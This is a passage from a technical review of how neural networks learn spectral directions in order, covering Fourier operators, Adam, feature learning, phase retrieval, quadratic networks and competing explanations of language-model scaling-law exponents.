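Two of the networks were Fourier neural operators, which transform a signal into waves, multiply each wave by trainable weights and transform the result back. The other two were fully connected. Each type came in a linear and a nonlinear version. The table gives the typical error at which training stalled.

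| Network | Variance falling as $k^{-4}$ | Equal variances |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected | $2.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | falls to machine precision |
| Linear Fourier operator | $3.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | loss still falling at the end |
| Nonlinear Fourier operator | $3.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | stalls far above machine precision |
| Nonlinear, fully connected | $4.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | stalls far above machine precision |

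When the variances are equal, the fully connected linear network learns the task exactly, but it stalls when they decay and nothing else changes. The nonlinear networks stall in both cases, so the input covariance is not their only source of slow directions. With decaying variances, the linear Fourier operator learns each wave at its own speed, which follows the input variance. The nonlinear Fourier operator mixes neighbouring waves, and the covariance only partly predicts the order in which it learns them.

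The order survived even though Adam rescales the gradient entries, which could have removed it. Adam divides each entry by its typical size plus a constant of $10^{-8}$, which prevents division by zero. By the end of training, the typical gradient was smaller than this constant for 93.5 to 99.9 per cent of the parameters of the nonlinear networks. Adam then divides nearly all entries by about the same number, so it acts like plain gradient descent with a larger step. With noisy labels the gradients would stay larger, so this explanation may not apply to most practical training runs.

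In the fully connected networks, the error beyond the first few waves was the same size at every output wavenumber, and all these waves reached that level at about the same step. This is compatible with the linear theory, because the theory orders the input directions, whereas this measurement runs over the output waves. A matrix with random initial entries maps every input wave to a mixture of all output waves, so the error left along slow input waves spreads over every output wavenumber. A linear network can therefore have a flat error across output wavenumbers while it learns its input directions strictly in order. For a network with many outputs, the checkpoint test should compute $c_i$ for each output separately and add up the squares.

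The final relative error is also a poor guide to the order in which a network learns the output waves. Ainslie and colleagues point out that the true solution shrinks with wavenumber while the error of these networks stays level. With decaying input variances, the relative error therefore grows as $k^4$, even though the network learns all the output waves at the same time.

### Networks that change their own features

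Nakamuta and Teramae solved a case in which training changes the features. Their two-layer linear network multiplies the inputs by one weight matrix to produce hidden features, then multiplies these by a second matrix. It has as many outputs as inputs, and the target acts separately on each eigenvector of the input covariance, with strength $w^*_i$.

The variance of the hidden features along direction $i$ is $\lambda_i$ times the squared first-layer weight for that direction. These weights start at equal size, so the variance initially falls as $i^{-a}$. Early in training, the weight along direction $i$ grows by an amount proportional to $\lambda_i w^*_i$. Once this growth exceeds the initial weight, the variance is proportional to $\lambda_i^3 (w^*_i)^2$, which falls as $i^{-(2a+b)}$.

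Once the network has learned a direction, the variance depends on which layer changed. If the second layer started much larger than the first, most of the change is in the first layer, whose weight becomes proportional to $w^*_i$, and the variance falls as $i^{-b}$. If the layers share the change, each contributes a factor $\sqrt{w^*_i}$.

| Stage of a direction | Local exponent of the features | With $a = 1.5$, $b = 2.5$ |
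|---|---|---|
| Not yet learned | $a$ | 1.5 |
| Being learned | $2a + b$ | 5.5 |
| Learned, mainly by the first layer | $b$ | 2.5 |
| Learned by both layers | $(a+b)/2$ | 2.0 |

At any given time, different directions are at different stages, so the spectrum bends, but far enough into the tail its exponent is still $a$. If the network's scaling keeps the weights close to their initial values, the exponent stays at $a$ throughout. Nakamuta and Teramae found the same contrast in a nonlinear network. When its features could change, the exponent moved from $a$ to $b$ over a finite range of directions, starting with the leading ones.

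In this model the speeds of the directions change, but their ranking does not. A test on a network with changing features should therefore recompute the covariance at every checkpoint. If the eigenvectors have barely moved, one can replace $\lambda_i\tau$ by the sum of $\eta\lambda_i$ over the steps, using the current eigenvalue at each step. If they have rotated, the errors along different directions no longer evolve independently. The model also assumes that the target and the inputs share their eigenvectors, which may not hold for real data.

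### A faster rate on hard targets

Changing features can also speed up learning. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, found that networks that learn features have a better exponent than networks with fixed features on hard targets ($b < a+1$) and the same exponent on easier ones.

A linear network with two layers and a single output shows why. When both layers start small and balanced, the combined weight vector $w$ moves at a speed proportional to its own length. After SGD has fitted $k^*$ directions, the squared length is about

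$$\sum_{i \le k^*} (w^*_i)^2 \propto (k^*)^{a+1-b}.$$

For $b < a+1$ this sum grows without limit, so training keeps accelerating. Let $x = (b-1)/a$ be the exponent with fixed features. The speed grows as $\tau^{(1-x)/2}$, which makes the effective time proportional to $t^{2/(1+x)}$ after training time $t$. The bias then falls as

$$t^{-2x/(1+x)}.$$

In the running example, the exponent rises from 1/2 to 2/3. For very hard targets, with $x$ close to 0, it almost doubles. With the CIFAR-10 estimate of $x = 0.20$, it would rise to 0.33, so halving the bias would take 8 times as much training instead of 32 times. If $b$ exceeds $a+1$, the length of $w^*$ is finite and the exponent stays at $x$, with no acceleration.

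The derivation assumes infinitesimal steps. With finite steps, the acceleration acts like a growing step size, and SGD becomes unstable unless the nominal step size shrinks to compensate. Runs must therefore start well below the stability limit to get the full gain. In experiments with nonlinear networks, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan still found the improvement on hard targets but not on easy ones.

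### Phase retrieval

In phase retrieval, the label is the square of a linear function, $y = (w^* \cdot x)^2$, and the model predicts $(w \cdot x)^2$. The name comes from imaging, where detectors record the intensity of light but not its phase. Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, solved this problem for Gaussian inputs with a power-law spectrum, total variance 1 and $a > 1$. They analysed gradient descent with infinitesimal steps on the exact risk. Each weight then follows

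$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = \lambda_i\,\big[\,4(1-3s)\,w_i + 8u\,w^*_i\,\big],$$

where $s = w^\top H w$ measures the size of the prediction, $u = w^\top H w^*$ measures its alignment with the target, and the target has size 1. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ still multiplies the speed of direction $i$, but $s$ and $u$ depend on all directions at once.

A random start in $d$ dimensions has an alignment of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the gradient is nearly zero. The alignment then grows exponentially and reaches a constant size after a time proportional to $\log d$. A steeper spectrum shortens this phase. Next, $u$ and $s$ approach 1. Braun and colleagues proved that the time to bring both within $\epsilon$ of 1 is at most of order $\epsilon^{-2a/(a-1)}\log(1/\epsilon)$, so for $a = 2$ halving $\epsilon$ increases this bound by a factor of about 16.

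Once $u$ and $s$ are close to 1, the equation reduces to $dw_i/dt \approx 8\lambda_i(w^*_i - w_i)$. This is the linear theory again, so the network fits the remaining directions in the tail in order of decreasing variance. For $a = 2$ and 10,000 directions, the formula predicts that after 35,000 units of time about 0.1 per cent of the variance-weighted error remains, but 90 per cent of the unweighted error. Halving the unweighted error takes about 1.3 million units.

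Phase retrieval also shows that a bad choice of features can invalidate the checkpoint test. The label does not change when $x$ changes sign, so it is uncorrelated with every input coordinate, and every $c_i$ computed from the raw inputs is zero from the start. One has to compare the weights directly or use products of input coordinates as features.

Braun and colleagues also simulated SGD and found that the unweighted error fell more slowly for steeper spectra, but they have no proof for SGD with finite steps.

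### Quadratic networks

Phase retrieval trains one unit that squares its input. A quadratic network sums many such units and can learn a target that is a sum of squared components, each with its own direction and strength. *Learning Quadratic Neural Networks in High Dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) studies one-pass SGD on such targets when the strengths follow a power law. The inputs have equal variance in every direction, so a linear model would learn all directions at the same speed.

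The quadratic network learns the components at separate times. In suitable units of time, the learned part $p$ of a component with strength $s$ follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(s - p).$$

The learned part grows exponentially at rate $s$ from a tiny initial value, then levels off at $s$. Suppose three components have strengths 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and each starts at $p = 10^{-6}$.

| Strength | Half learned at time | From 10% to 90% learned |
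|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 11.6 to 16.0 |
| 1/2 | 26.2 | 21.8 to 30.6 |
| 1/4 | 49.7 | 40.9 to 58.5 |

The learning periods do not overlap, so the loss falls in steps with plateaus between them. With many components whose strengths fall as $j^{-q}$, the steps merge into a smooth curve. After time $t$ the network has learned about $t^{1/q}$ components, up to a logarithmic factor, and the squared strengths of the remaining components add up to a loss proportional to $t^{-(2-1/q)}$.

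A power-law loss curve can therefore arise even when the input covariance has no structure. Here the strength of each component in the label determines the order in which they are learned, whereas under linear SGD the labels do not affect the learning speeds. A checkpoint test would distinguish the quadratic network from a linear model because the network's error along each component stays flat for a long time before it drops. In a linear model, the logarithm of the error along a direction being learned falls at a constant rate from the first step.

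### The loss curves of language models

The test loss of language models falls roughly as a power law in the amount of training text, and there are rival explanations for this. In the spectral explanation, the power law comes from summing the loss over the directions not yet fitted. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) derives power-law loss curves from random features that stay fixed during training.

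A sceptic could accept the derivation but question its importance. If random features are enough to produce a power law, the curve cannot show that a model has learned useful representations. One could draw Gaussian inputs with the same covariance as the features of real text, label them with a linear rule, and get a similar loss curve from data that contain no grammar or facts. A smooth loss curve also does not show when a particular ability appears. This objection limits what one can infer from a loss curve, but it does not conflict with the predicted order in which SGD fits the directions.

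In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) reject the assumption that language models use fixed features. Language models learn syntactic and semantic features, and earlier work found that kernel methods and shallow networks fail even on simple artificial grammars. The paper's explanation starts from how far back in a text a model can look.

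The correlation between two tokens that are $n$ positions apart falls as $n^{-\beta}$. In a training set of $P$ tokens, the sampling noise in this correlation is about $P^{-1/2}$. The model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance of about

$$n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous $n$ tokens, exceeds its limit by an amount that falls as $n^{-\gamma}$. If the model quickly learns to use everything within distance $n^*$, its excess loss is this amount at $n = n^*$, which falls as $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$.

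| Text | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted exponent | Data needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short generated stories) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | about 140 times as much |

Cagnetta and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers on increasing amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the error bars. For a stricter test, they recorded the loss separately for each context length $n$, multiplied it by $n^\gamma$ and plotted it against $P/n^{2\beta}$. The curves for different $n$ fell on a single curve, as the theory predicts. For the LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, the curves appeared to line up better with $\beta$ between 0.6 and 0.7 than with the measured 0.88.

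The evidence has two main weaknesses. The estimate of $\gamma$ comes from the losses of trained models, so it is not fully independent of the curves it predicts, although several architectures gave similar values. The experiments also reached effective distances of only a few tens of tokens, and for WikiText the value of $\beta$ describes only the first 32 positions. Current language models train on far more text and use far longer contexts.

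Matching the exponent is not enough to choose between the two explanations. With fixed features and the best number of passes over noisy data, the excess risk falls as $N^{-(b-1)/b}$, so a suitable $b$ reproduces any exponent below 1. TinyStories would need $b = 1.23$ and WikiText $b = 1.16$, and both values are plausible. Supporting the spectral explanation requires measuring $a$ and $b$ from the features first, then using them to predict the exponent.

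A better test would train two architectures with clearly different measured values of $a$ and $b$ on the same text. In the spectral explanation, the exponent depends on the network as well as the data, as Bordelon and Pehlevan found when they compared convolutional with fully connected networks. In Cagnetta and colleagues' explanation, the exponent $\gamma/(2\beta)$ depends only on the text, so all architectures that learn quickly within the distance $n^*$ should share it. Their two types of transformer did share one exponent, but these transformers are so similar that their spectra may be nearly the same too.

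One could also run both collapse tests on the same checkpoints. The spectral explanation predicts that errors along the eigenvectors fall on one curve when plotted against $\lambda_i\tau$, and the context explanation predicts that losses at different context lengths fall on one curve when plotted against $P/n^{2\beta}$. If only one collapse occurs, it is much stronger evidence for the explanation that predicts it than a matching slope would be. If both occur, the two explanations may describe the same learning process, with longer contexts corresponding to directions of lower variance.
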